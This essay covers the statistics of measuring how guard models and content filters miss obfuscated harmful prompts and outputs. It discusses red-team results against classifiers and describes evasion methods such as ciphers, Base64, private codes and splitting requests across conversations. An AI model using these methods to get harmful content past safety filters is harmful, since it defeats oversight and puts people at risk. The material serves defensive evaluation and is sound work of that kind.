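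The keyboard transform is easier to address because each key corresponds to a fixed letter. A lookup table could undo nearly all of it before the request reaches the guard, but the guard does not come with such a normaliser.

Training a guard on disguised prompts doesn't guarantee that it will judge answers correctly either. The developers kept one test set unused until the guard was final. It contains 71 harmless answers to jailbreak attempts, mostly from role-play, and the guard flagged 40 of them (56%). The developers had given the guard each answer without its prompt.

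### Using a larger model as the judge

A general-purpose model can usually read more forms of text than a small guard. In tests by Xin and colleagues, o3 flagged nearly all the encrypted prompts, while Llama Guard missed most of them. At o3's price of about a cent per text, a service with a million messages a day would pay around $10,000 a day, and each user would wait several seconds before seeing an answer. Prices have probably fallen since, but so has the cost of small guards.

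Instructions alone can't turn every model into a judge. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports results for its guard's base model with a prompt that described the task but no fine-tuning. The model missed 93% of the harmful requests in the paper's Russian test and flagged between 49% and 77% of harmless answers, depending on the test set.

A larger model isn't always better at unfamiliar forms either. The same team considered using a model with 32 billion parameters to label their training data. On a difficult subset, it flagged 82.7% of harmless requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout, compared with 25.3% for their own small model, so they dropped the idea. The large model presumably hadn't been trained on Russian typed in the wrong layout, as the small one had.

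In *SinoGlyphBench*, warning judges that text might be disguised helped little on average. Stock apologies and changes of style can also mislead judges, even when the text is legible.

The false-positive rate for each transform should count in proportion to how many harmless messages arrive in that form. Ordinary users rarely write to chatbots in Morse code, so it seems reasonable for an operator to accept a judge that flags all of it. That policy would be bad for the other forms that these detectors confuse with attacks, because people leave the keyboard in the wrong layout by accident, programmers paste Base64 while fixing software, and novelists ask for elaborate fictional scenes.

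### Reading the model's own activations

A separate guard may be unable to decode a cipher that the chat model can. A probe on the chat model's activations avoids this mismatch because it uses the information the chat model has extracted from the text. If the chat model can't decode the cipher, the probe will find nothing, but the model can't follow the request either.

The cipher experiment in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* supports this argument, because the same probe worked on the ciphers only after the model had learned to read them. But the result is an AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. A probe can rank harmful texts above harmless ones very well overall and still miss many harmful texts at the low false-positive rate a busy service needs.

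Probes that score each token as the model generates it also tend to react to single words, so one alarming term can push the score over the threshold. The paper's method averages the scores over windows of 16 tokens and then takes the mean of the eight highest windows, so that a harmful verdict requires high scores in several places in the text. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this raised recall by about 36% relative to an earlier probe. Long expert conversations full of technical terms still cause false alarms, and the researchers didn't test the probe against attackers who adapt to it.

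On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe has only 262,000 parameters, while a classifier made by fine-tuning the same model adds about 90 million. The two did equally well on conversations about biology, but the probe was better on chemistry and worse on a general set of high-stakes conversations. The probe's main practical drawback is that an operator needs the chat model's activations, which companies that sell access to a model don't normally provide.

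### Judging the answer together with the prompt

Some answers can be understood only alongside their prompts. Suppose a user tells a model to call the cat "the guest" and its food "tea". The model's answer, "serve the guest some tea", looks like advice about hospitality. A detector that receives only the answer cannot recover the meaning, however capable it is.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind, which used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer alone. In automated tests, the system resisted jailbreaks that its developers had held out. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations.

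*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that red teams later got past the two-classifier design. Some attacks spread a request over a longer text, and others had the model disguise its answer. The researchers replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt first, then checks the answer in small batches as the model writes it, using the prompt as context for each batch. The exchange classifier needed no special training because the existing prompt classifier worked well on whole exchanges.

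The new classifier was larger than the old answer classifier, so the system cost 50% more to run. They cut the cost in two steps. First, they had a cheap classifier read everything and pass only the suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic, to the expensive one. The cheap classifier can afford many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything itself. Then they replaced it with a probe on the chat model's activations. In the final version, the probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system combines both scores:

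final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part alone because the parts make different mistakes. Their scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers.

Red teams tried to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

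| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are large. If the version in the first row costs about as much as the original system did, the final version adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model.

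The evidence on robustness is weaker. The exchange classifier had about half as many vulnerabilities per query as the older design, but the counts are very small. If both systems had the same true rate, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about a quarter of the time. The two systems also protected different models, and the questions and the payments to red-teamers changed partway through. The results all favour the exchange classifier, which is encouraging, but they don't establish how much it helped.

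The refusal figures need a similar correction. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the original system's 0.38%. But their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the new design. The final system also refused slightly more than the two versions before it. None of these is strictly a false-positive rate, because some of the refused messages may have been harmful. But they come from real traffic, which most studies of guard models lack.

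These results don't measure the detector gap, because nobody ran plain and disguised versions of the same requests through the four systems. The red-team results show how hard it was to find an attack that worked on most of the questions, which depends on who is looking. In the official programme, no one found an attack that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions in detail. Experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version without finding such an attack.

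## What does a measured gap say about the harm that got through?

A 28-point detector gap describes one detector on one test set, where every harmful item appears in both plain and obfuscated form. In deployment, the number of misses also depends on how much of the harmful content people or models obfuscate.

### The mix of plain and obfuscated content

Let *s* be the share of harmful items that are obfuscated, *R*ₚ the recall on plain items and *R*ₒ the recall on obfuscated ones. The share of all harmful items that the detector misses is:

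Miss rate = (1 − *s*)(1 − *R*ₚ) + *s*(1 − *R*ₒ)

Rearranging gives:

Miss rate = (1 − *R*ₚ) + *s*(*R*ₚ − *R*ₒ)

The last bracket is the detector gap. With the recalls from the 200-prompt example (90% and 62%), 1,000 harmful items would produce these misses:

| Share obfuscated | Plain items missed | Obfuscated items missed | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 19 | 11.4% |
| 50% | 50 | 190 | 24% |
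| 90% | 10 | 342 | 35.2% |

If 5% of harmful items are obfuscated, closing the gap would only lower the miss rate from 11.4% to 10%, so the operator would do better to work on plain text. If 90% are obfuscated, closing the gap would prevent nearly three quarters of the misses.

Most operators don't know *s*, but they can estimate it from the items the detector flagged. Reviewers count the plain and obfuscated items, and the operator divides each count by the detector's recall for that type. In the 50% row, the detector flags 450 plain items and 310 obfuscated ones, so the true numbers are 450/0.90 = 500 and 310/0.62 = 500. The raw counts would put the obfuscated share at 41%, which is too low because the detector has lower recall on obfuscated items. This method doesn't work for a transform that the detector never catches, because there are no flagged items to count.

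Collections of real jailbreaks can have the same bias. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes 16,850 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. The researchers started with conversations in which OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged the prompt or the response, then kept the prompts that drew a harmful answer from a 7-billion-parameter model, as judged by Llama Guard. The collection therefore excludes any disguised exchange that OpenAI's filter missed, and probably also encoded prompts that the small model couldn't decode.

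The share of obfuscated words also varies between sources. *Neural Character-based Composition Models for Abuse Detection* (2018) reports that Wikipedia comments used more standard language than tweets. All the racist tweets in the paper's data came from five users, so tweets from five other people might have had a very different share.

### From flagged items to harmful ones

An operator usually knows how many items the detector flagged, but not how many were harmful. Medical screening has the same problem. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, Rogan and Gladen (1978) showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of the share of people who have the disease, and worked out a correction that uses the test's recall and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate).

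Let θ be the true share of harmful items, *R* the recall and *S* the specificity. The detector flags harmful items at the rate *R* and harmless ones at the rate 1 − *S*, so the share it flags overall is:

*p* = θ*R* + (1 − θ)(1 − *S*)

Collecting the terms in θ gives:

*p* = θ(*R* + *S* − 1) + (1 − *S*)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

θ = (*p* + *S* − 1) / (*R* + *S* − 1)

The denominator is recall minus the false-positive rate. If it is zero, the detector flags harmful and harmless items at the same rate. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the flags then carry no information about the true share.

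Suppose a detector reads 10,000 model outputs and flags 150 of them, with a specificity of 99.5%. The numerator is 0.015 + 0.995 − 1 = 0.01. Suppose also that a paired test on outputs found the same recalls as before, 90% and 62%. The right recall to use depends on the mix:

| Harmful outputs obfuscated | Recall | Estimated harmful outputs | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 112 | 11 |
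| Half | 76% | 132 | 32 |
| All | 62% | 163 | 62 |

In each row, about 101 of the flags are correct and 49 are false alarms. From the first row to the last, the estimated number of harmful outputs rises by less than half, but the estimated number of misses rises more than fivefold. An operator can therefore tolerate some error in recall when estimating roughly how many harmful outputs the model produces, but not when estimating how many got through.

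In the last row, the number of flags (150) is close to the number of harmful outputs (163), but only because 49 false alarms offset most of the 62 misses. Errors also partly offset each other in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where a language-model judge checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. The judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but its overall rate was only four points too low.

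### How precise is the corrected figure?

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language-model judges. If the tester measured recall on *m*₁ harmful items and specificity on *m*₀ harmless ones, and the detector then read *n* items in use, the variance of the estimate is approximately:

Var(θ) = [ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + θ²*R*(1 − *R*)/*m*₁ + (1 − θ)²*S*(1 − *S*)/*m*₀ ] / (*R* + *S* − 1)²

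In the middle row of the example, if the tester used 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless outputs, the standard error is about 34 outputs, so the 95% interval around the estimate of 132 runs from roughly 65 to 200. About three quarters of the variance comes from specificity and less than 3% from recall. When harm is rare, a tiny false-positive rate produces many of the flags, so a small error in that rate has a large effect on the estimate.

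A medical example from Edwards and colleagues has the same weakness. In a survey, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The specificity estimate came from 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive.

The corrected figure can be negative if the detector flags fewer items than its false-positive rate alone would produce. In the recommender study, this happened to three of the four corrected rates for a film catalogue, where the specificity was estimated from only three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to estimate how often reviews of scientific papers overlap, set such results to zero. That is a sensible convention, but the zero isn't evidence that there was no harm.

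The correction fails completely when a detector flags nothing, because *p* is then zero and the numerator can't be positive, whatever the recall. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automated check on a chatbot that takes food orders. The check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. These defects were mistakes in handling orders, but the same arithmetic applies to harmful content.

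An operator could instead have people label a random sample of outputs. In the 10,000-output example, labelling 1,200 outputs at random would give a standard error of about 33, about the same as using those labels to measure recall and specificity. Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison on data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. None of the seven judges they tried was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone. Random labelling also requires no assumption about recall, though the labellers have to recognise obfuscated harm.

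### When recall from a test doesn't hold in use

The correction allows the harmful share to differ between the test set and real traffic. For example, half the test set can be harmful even if only 1% of traffic is. But as Lee and colleagues explain, the detector must have the same recall on truly harmful items in the test set as in traffic, and the same false positive rate on truly harmless ones. This requirement fails if the test set is full of ciphers and the traffic is full of typos, because recall will not match.

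Testers usually choose transforms because they are interesting or easy to program, not because people often use them. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, tried to fix this by collecting more than 600,000 altered spellings from real online text. Ye, Le and Lee (2023), in *NoisyHate*, then inserted such spellings into user comments to test toxicity detectors.

Even *NoisyHate* doesn't reproduce how often each type of misspelling appears in real posts. Repeated letters were so common that Ye and colleagues oversampled the rarer types. This makes the test better for comparing types, but a detector's average recall on it isn't the recall to expect on a platform.

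Detectors also change over time. *NoisyHate* lists four published examples that once fooled Google's Perspective. In one, misspelling "idiot" as "idiiot" had cut the score from 0.84 to 0.20. By 2022, Perspective scored the misspelled version at 0.88 and all four examples above 0.5. Four examples are too few to show how much the overall gap shrank, but anyone who reused the old results would probably have overestimated how much Perspective missed.

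Attacks also change, so a measured miss rate can go out of date. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector of jailbreak prompts on one month of data from 2023. Over the following nine months, without updates, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. If 1,000 jailbreaks arrive at the end of that period and there are no false alarms, the detector flags 945. An operator who still assumes a 0.2% miss rate would estimate 947 jailbreaks in all, which is only 5% too low. But the operator would also estimate that two got through, when the true number is 55.

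That study assumes that attackers don't adapt to the detector. If they do, the corrected estimate of missed harm can fall while the real amount rises. In the example with 132 harmful outputs, suppose users learn to request forms that lower the detector's recall from 76% to 50%. The detector now flags about 115 outputs instead of 150. Using the old recall, the operator would estimate 87 harmful outputs, with 21 missed, when the real number missed has risen from 32 to 66.

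Recall can also vary with what the harmful items are about. Llama Guard 3 8B's recall ranged from 99% on blatant requests to 7.5% on unsafe code-generation items. In the 10,000-output example, 150 flags would imply about 102 harmful outputs at 99% recall and about 1,430 at 7.5%. At 7.5% recall, the correction divides by only 0.07, which multiplies any error in the other figures by about 14.

Error rates can depend on which model wrote the text. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had one language model judge whether two others had answered biology questions correctly. The denominator of the correction was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. In the study's worst case, using one set of error rates for two models reversed which appeared more accurate. The study tested judgments of correctness, not harm, but an operator who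 replaces the chat model behind an output detector would be wise to remeasure the detector's recall.

Splitting the traffic into groups can help. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of recordings from industrial machines, corrects each group of recordings separately. Its reviewers had a false-positive rate of 57.9% on a blind test of the hardest recordings. The researchers assumed 15–30% for a group that mixed hard and easy recordings, and 5–10% for the easy groups. An operator could separate encoded outputs from the rest and use a different recall and specificity for each. Software can sort Base64 from plain English fairly well, but it can't reliably separate paraphrases from other ordinary writing.

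### Ordinary users and determined adversaries

For people who aren't trying to evade the detector, the right input is average recall, weighted by how often each transform occurs. In the earlier example, recall was 62%, 80% and 86% under three transforms, so the simple average is 76%. If 10% of the obfuscated items use the first transform, 30% the second and 60% the third, the weighted average is 82%.

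For determined adversaries, who can try all three, the right input is worst-case recall (the share of items caught under every transform). Suppose it is 40%, and 100 adversaries each send one harmful item in all three forms. The detector misses 38 + 20 + 14 = 72 of the 300 messages, or 24%, but 60 of the 100 adversaries get at least one version through. The miss rate in a log of individual messages would therefore be much lower than the share of adversaries who succeed.

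The right measure also depends on the kind of harm. For insults on a social network, the amount that readers see is a reasonable measure, and an average is appropriate. For instructions that could help someone build a weapon, one complete answer may be enough, so an operator should plan around worst-case recall even if very few users are that persistent.

Worst-case recall can still be too optimistic, because it covers only the transforms on the tester's list. The automated attack that Xin and colleagues adapted to a filter kept revising until an answer passed, so it wasn't limited to a fixed set of transforms.

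Most services face both ordinary users and adversaries, so it makes sense to estimate the detector's miss rate separately for each group. A single blended rate would be too high for ordinary users and too low for adversaries.

### Does an output count if its recipient can't read it?

Some harmful prompts that a detector misses don't lead to a harmful answer, because the model can't decode them. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that none of the chat models in its tests could decode ROT13, and that Llama 3.1 8B couldn't decode Base64 either. A detector that misses such a prompt has still missed an attempt to get a harmful answer.

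With outputs, the recipient is usually a person, who can paste Base64 into a free decoder. "Can't decode" should therefore apply only if the recipient couldn't recover the content with ordinary tools. A correct Base64 answer then counts as harmful, and so does an answer in a private code that the user set up earlier in the conversation. If the model garbles the cipher so badly that nobody can recover the instructions, the answer doesn't count as harmful.

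When a chat model tries to comply but encodes its answer incorrectly, the output is worth recording as a failure of the model's refusals, because a more capable model might encode the same answer correctly. Counting it as a detector miss would mix two problems with different remedies.

User posts are harder to classify because some readers can decode them and others can't. A coded insult may not hurt a target who can't read it, but a coded call for violence still reaches the people it was written for. For each policy, an operator has to decide which readers' ability to decode a post matters.

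The choice can change the results substantially. Suppose an output test has the same counts as the 200-prompt example, and 20 of the 60 answers caught only in plain form are unrecoverable once obfuscated. Removing those pairs raises obfuscated recall from 62% to 69% (124 of 180) and lowers plain recall slightly, to 89% (160 of 180). The gap shrinks from 28 points to 20, although the detector hasn't changed. The operator should also leave unrecoverable items out of *s*, or the miss rate will combine figures based on two definitions of harm.

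### A small gap with poor recall

Whether a small gap makes up for poor recall depends on the mix. Here is the example detector (A) beside an invented one (C) that catches 70% of plain items and 68% of obfuscated ones:

| Share obfuscated | A misses (gap 28 points) | C misses (gap 2 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.4% | 30.1% |
| 50% | 24% | 31% |
| 90% | 35.2% | 31.8% |

C is the better choice only if more than about 77% of harmful items are obfuscated. Because its gap is small, the operator can predict its miss rate almost without knowing *s*, but that rate is high.

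This happened in the test by Eiras and colleagues, where ShieldGemma 9B missed about half of the harmful answers whether or not a model had rewritten them as lists.

Poor recall in both forms can come from a threshold that is too high or a policy that leaves out the relevant kind of harm. Another problem arose with the food-ordering chatbot. In a later set of 220 conversations, the language-model judge wrote 114 notes about faults in how the chatbot handled carts or order confirmations, and the system filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because it had no suitable category. The check that could fail a conversation ignored the judge's scores and responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules, so obfuscating the conversations would probably have produced a gap of zero.

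## What follows when no gap was found, or none was measured?

A report that a detector has "no known gap" could rest on a large test, a tiny one or no test at all. Here is an invented set of results for one detector on four transforms:

| Transform | Harmful pairs tested | Missed in plain form | Missed when obfuscated | Highest plausible miss rate when obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 1,000 | 50 | 52 | 6.5% |
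| Leetspeak | 100 | 0 | 0 | 3% |
| ROT13 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 26% |
| Base64 | 0 | Unknown | Unknown | 100% |

The last column is the upper 95% confidence limit. The detector missed no ROT13 items, but its true miss rate on ROT13 could easily be higher than its rate on look-alike letters, where it missed 52 items. A developer could truthfully report no significant gap for any transform, and a reader would learn almost nothing about ROT13 or Base64.

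### A gap close to zero

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that the gap is small. Suppose a tester runs 50 pairs, and the detector catches five items only in plain form and one only when obfuscated. The gap is 8 points, and the mid-*p* version of McNemar's test gives *p* = 0.125, so the gap could be due to chance. But its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 17 points, so the tester can't rule out a serious weakness.

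It is better to decide in advance how large a gap would matter, and then check that the whole interval falls below that figure. Suppose that in the look-alike test above, the detector caught 20 items only in plain form and 18 only when obfuscated. The gap is 0.2 points, with an interval from −1.0 to 1.4. An operator who would tolerate a gap of 2 points can treat this as good evidence that look-alike letters make little difference.

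A finding of no gap still needs a test on benign content in the same obfuscated form, because a detector that flags nearly everything in that form, as Granite Guardian 3.1 8B did with leetspeak, will also have no gap.

### No misses in a small test

When a test finds no misses, a shortcut called the rule of three gives the upper limit on the miss rate. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

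(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the logarithm of the left side is close to −*np*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a detector misses none of 100 items, the upper limit on its miss rate is 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 items without a miss, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications. They call it Hanley's formula, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published in 1983, and advise using it only for more than 30 cases. For ten items, it gives a limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

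The rule applies only to the kind of item tested. Testing 100 leetspeak items gives no evidence about ROT13, and testing 100 blunt requests gives little evidence about subtle ones. Spreading 100 items over ten transforms leaves ten for each, so the limit for any one transform is 26%. Ten versions of each of ten prompts don't count as 100 independent items.

Testing many transforms raises the chance that at least one of the upper limits on the miss rate is wrong. If a tester tries 20 transforms on 100 items each and finds no misses, the 95% upper limit for each transform is about 3%. For all 20 limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each must rise to about 6%.

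In one of the better results for outputs, Llama Guard 3 8B missed no more harmful answers after a model rewrote them as stories, but the test included only 50 harmful answers. Even if the guard caught every story whose original it had caught, the true loss could still be as high as 6% of answers by the rule of three.

### No test at all

If nobody has tested a detector on a transform, its recall on that transform could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Results for similar transforms don't narrow this range much. WildGuard blocked most harmful prompts containing zero-width characters but none written in full-width letters, although both transforms only swap or add Unicode characters. An untested transform should therefore be recorded as "unmeasured" rather than as a gap of zero.

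The missing figure matters more if obfuscation is common. For a detector that misses 10% of plain harmful items, the overall miss rate could fall anywhere in these ranges:

| Share of harmful items obfuscated | Overall miss rate if it catches all obfuscated items | If it catches none |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| 50% | 5% | 55% |
| 90% | 1% | 91% |

An operator could skip the test if they had good reason to think that only 5% of harmful items were obfuscated, but finding few obfuscated items among the flagged ones isn't a good reason to think so.

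A low count of flagged outputs has the same problem. If a detector flags three harmful outputs in a month, and the model wrote another 500 in a cipher the detector can't decode, the count is still three. The Rogan-Gladen correction can't help, because it requires the detector's recall as an input.

### Reviewing only what the detector flagged

Many operators have people check flagged outputs. This measures precision, but it can't reveal misses, because every miss is among the outputs that nobody checked. An operator who calculates recall from the reviewed outputs alone will get 100%, however bad the detector is.

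Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors send patients with an abnormal scan for a biopsy and send most of the others home, so a study of biopsied patients contains few of the cases that the scan missed. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983, and Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an invented screening programme for 500 people:

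| Scan result | People | Biopsied | Cancer found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 100 × 50/75 = 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 400 × 5/40 = 50 |

Among the people who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. Scaling each group up to its full size changes the result to 67 of 117, or 57%.

The correction assumes that, within each row, whether a patient was biopsied did not depend on whether they were ill. An operator breaks this assumption by reviewing only the unflagged outputs that users complained about. People complain about insults, but a user who asked for instructions to make a weapon and got them has no reason to complain.

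A few cases can also change the corrected figure a lot. If the 40 biopsies had found one cancer instead of five, the scan's corrected recall would be 87%, and if they had found none, it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a 435-participant study of a self-collected swab test for cervical cancer that reported a corrected recall of 100%. The study found no false negatives, and they calculate that a single one would have lowered the figure to 70%.

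Checking unflagged outputs less rigorously than flagged ones causes a related bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the standard follow-up test, while researchers used a different standard for the other 74. An operator does something similar by having trained staff check flagged outputs and a cheap language model check unflagged ones. If that model can't read the disguised text either, the operator won't find what the detector missed.

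### Reviewing a random sample of the rest

The direct remedy is to review a random sample of the outputs that the detector passed. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) sets out the method for document searches, where the reviewer samples both the documents that a search retrieved and those it left behind. For a detector, the estimate is:

Recall = harmful outputs flagged / (harmful outputs flagged + estimated harmful outputs passed)

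Take the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, of which 132 are harmful. The detector flags 150, of which 100 are harmful, and passes the other 32 harmful ones among 9,850 unflagged outputs. Its true recall is 76%. A reviewer who reads 500 of the unflagged outputs at random, and recognises every harmful one, will get one of these results:

| Harmful outputs found in 500 | Chance of this result | Estimated misses in all | Estimated recall |
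|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 32% | 20 | 84% |
| 2 | 26% | 39 | 72% |
| 3 | 14% | 59 | 63% |
| 4 or more | 8% | 79 or more | 56% or less |

The reviewer has a one-in-five chance of finding nothing and reporting a perfect detector. The rule of three prevents that mistake. If the reviewer finds no misses in 500 unflagged outputs, up to 0.6% of all the unflagged outputs could still be harmful. That is 59 outputs, so recall could be as low as 63%. Even a reviewer who finds two misses can only say that recall is probably between 41% and 95%.

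*Needle in a Haystack* (2020) concludes that plain random sampling becomes impractical for estimating recall when positive cases are very rare. If one unflagged output in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer has to read about 30,000 outputs to expect to find three harmful ones, which takes 500 hours at one minute each.

Sorting the outputs first can reduce the reviewers' work. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), a paper on the EU's law on online platforms, proposes that a classifier group visible comments by how likely they are to break the rules. Reviewers then read a random sample from each group and scale the results up. The classifier can't bias the estimate, because people judge every sampled comment, but a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise.

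Obfuscation is likely to make the classifier poor in this way. Suppose it sorts the 9,850 unflagged outputs into 1,000 suspicious ones and 8,850 others, and the reviewer reads 180 of the first group and 320 of the second. If 24 of the 32 misses are in the suspicious group, the standard error falls from 24 outputs under plain random sampling to 18. If the classifier can't recognize obfuscated content and only three of the misses are in that group, the standard error rises to 28, and the operator would have done better without sorting.

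All of this also assumes that reviewers can recognise harmful content when it is obfuscated. A reviewer who sees a line of Base64, or a euphemism known only in one online community, may well mark it harmless. If reviewers can't recognise half of the 32 misses, the estimate will centre on 16, and a larger sample will only make the operator more confident in the wrong number. Decoding tools help with Base64. An operator can also plant known obfuscated items in the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch, although this only tests them on types of obfuscation the operator already knows about.

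### Estimating misses from the overlap of two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and fishing again. If a quarter of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. The same calculation works for two detectors that read the same outputs:

Estimated harmful outputs = (caught by A × caught by B) / caught by both

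Suppose that, after reviewers remove the false alarms, A has caught 100 harmful outputs and B has caught 80, with 60 caught by both. The estimated total is 100 × 80/60, or about 133. Together the detectors caught 120, so about 13 got past both. This method appeals to operators because nobody has to read the unflagged outputs.

The method assumes that B is equally likely to catch a harmful output whether or not A catches it. Detectors trained on similar data will usually violate this assumption. In the earlier example where B caught everything that A caught, the overlap formula would give zero as the number of prompts that both detectors missed, but the actual number was 30.

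In the extreme case, both detectors miss the same kind of content entirely. If the traffic also contains 50 harmful outputs in a cipher that neither detector can read, none of the three counts changes and the estimate stays at 133. This is realistic, since ciphers defeated most of the detectors that Bassani and Sanchez tested. A third detector helps only if it can read something that the other two can't.

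The estimate can also be too high. A keyword list catches mostly plain text, and a filter for odd-looking text catches mostly encoded text, so they will rarely catch the same item. With an overlap of five instead of 60, the formula would give 1,600 harmful outputs. The dependable lower limit is therefore the 120 confirmed catches, not the estimate.

### What an unsuccessful search proves

Red teams often report that they searched for a way past a safeguard and didn't find one. Feng and Stiller used their models with secret codes to measure how much such a search can overlook. They studied leaks from models rather than misses by detectors, but someone searching for a disguise that defeats a detector can also overlook one that works.

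For each code, they built 4,096 prompts by combining eight options for each of four features, such as the role given to the model and the format of the answer. They ran every prompt and recorded which ones made the model leak, giving them a complete answer key. Of the 48 pairs of a code and a trained model, 30 leaked on at least one prompt.

An auditor who checked 256 of the 4,096 prompts at random would have seen no leak in an expected 41% of the 30 leaking pairs. Most of these failures come from 13 pairs in which at most seven prompts leaked. If only one prompt leaks, the auditor has to check 3,892 of the 4,096 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

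If none of 256 randomly chosen prompts leaks, an auditor can say that few of the 4,096 prompts leak, but not that none does. The rule of three allows up to 48 leaking prompts, and Feng and Stiller's exact limit, which accounts for the fixed number of prompts, is 46.

A more targeted search didn't fix this. One method concentrated on prompts similar to those that had already leaked. With 256 checks, it typically found 28% of the leaking prompts, compared with an expected 6% for random selection. But it found nothing for 43% of the leaking pairs, because it can't target its search until it finds a first leak. A red team that reports hundreds of successful attacks may likewise have concentrated on a single weakness.

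Even a complete check applies only to the conditions tested. One model leaked its code on a single prompt when the program ran prompts in batches of eight, but on none when it ran them one at a time.

Feng and Stiller also asked whether an auditor could prove that a model never leaks without trying every prompt. They assume that the auditor has a full description of the model, that prompts have a maximum length and that a fixed program decides what counts as a leak. For models that always give the same answer to the same prompt, the problem is co-NP-complete, so no method can solve it efficiently in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Efficient proofs exist for some very simplified models, but none of these models is close to a real chatbot. Any such proof also covers only the disguises that the program that defines a leak can undo.

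### Limits in principle

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that no filter can reliably judge outputs by their meaning. They start from the principle that if an answer is forbidden, so is any encoded version the user can decode.

Suppose a company forbids its chatbot to reveal that a product launches on Friday, and a user has given the chatbot a private code in which "feed the cat" stands for that fact. By this principle, the filter should block "feed the cat". But any permitted sentence could have a forbidden meaning in some code, and the filter cannot determine which code the user has. The only way to guarantee that it stops every forbidden message is to block everything.

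The proof assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes and that the filter has no access to the code. It also holds the filter to a standard of zero misses, so it has little bearing on an operator who would accept a miss rate of 1%. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real models make mistakes with complicated transformations, though a model that can run programs could avoid many of these mistakes. Attackers also rarely know in advance which outputs the filter permits, so they tend to use general ciphers, whose output looks much stranger than "feed the cat".

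The theorem covers only filters on outputs, and a detector that reads the whole exchange may see the user set up the code. Glukhov and colleagues reply that a user can supply the code as a computer program, and that no general method can determine what an arbitrary program does without running it. Strictly, that result holds for idealised computers with unlimited memory, but they cite the long struggle to detect malware as evidence that the problem is also hard in practice.

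Their other argument, which matters more for measurement, is that a user can ask for several harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful. No single output breaks the rules, so a detector that passes them all makes no mistake on any item. It could have perfect recall on a matched test even while users were assembling harmful content this way.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, under assumptions from cryptography, one can build a language model for which no prompt filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones if the filter runs much faster than the model.

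### Reporting what a test covered

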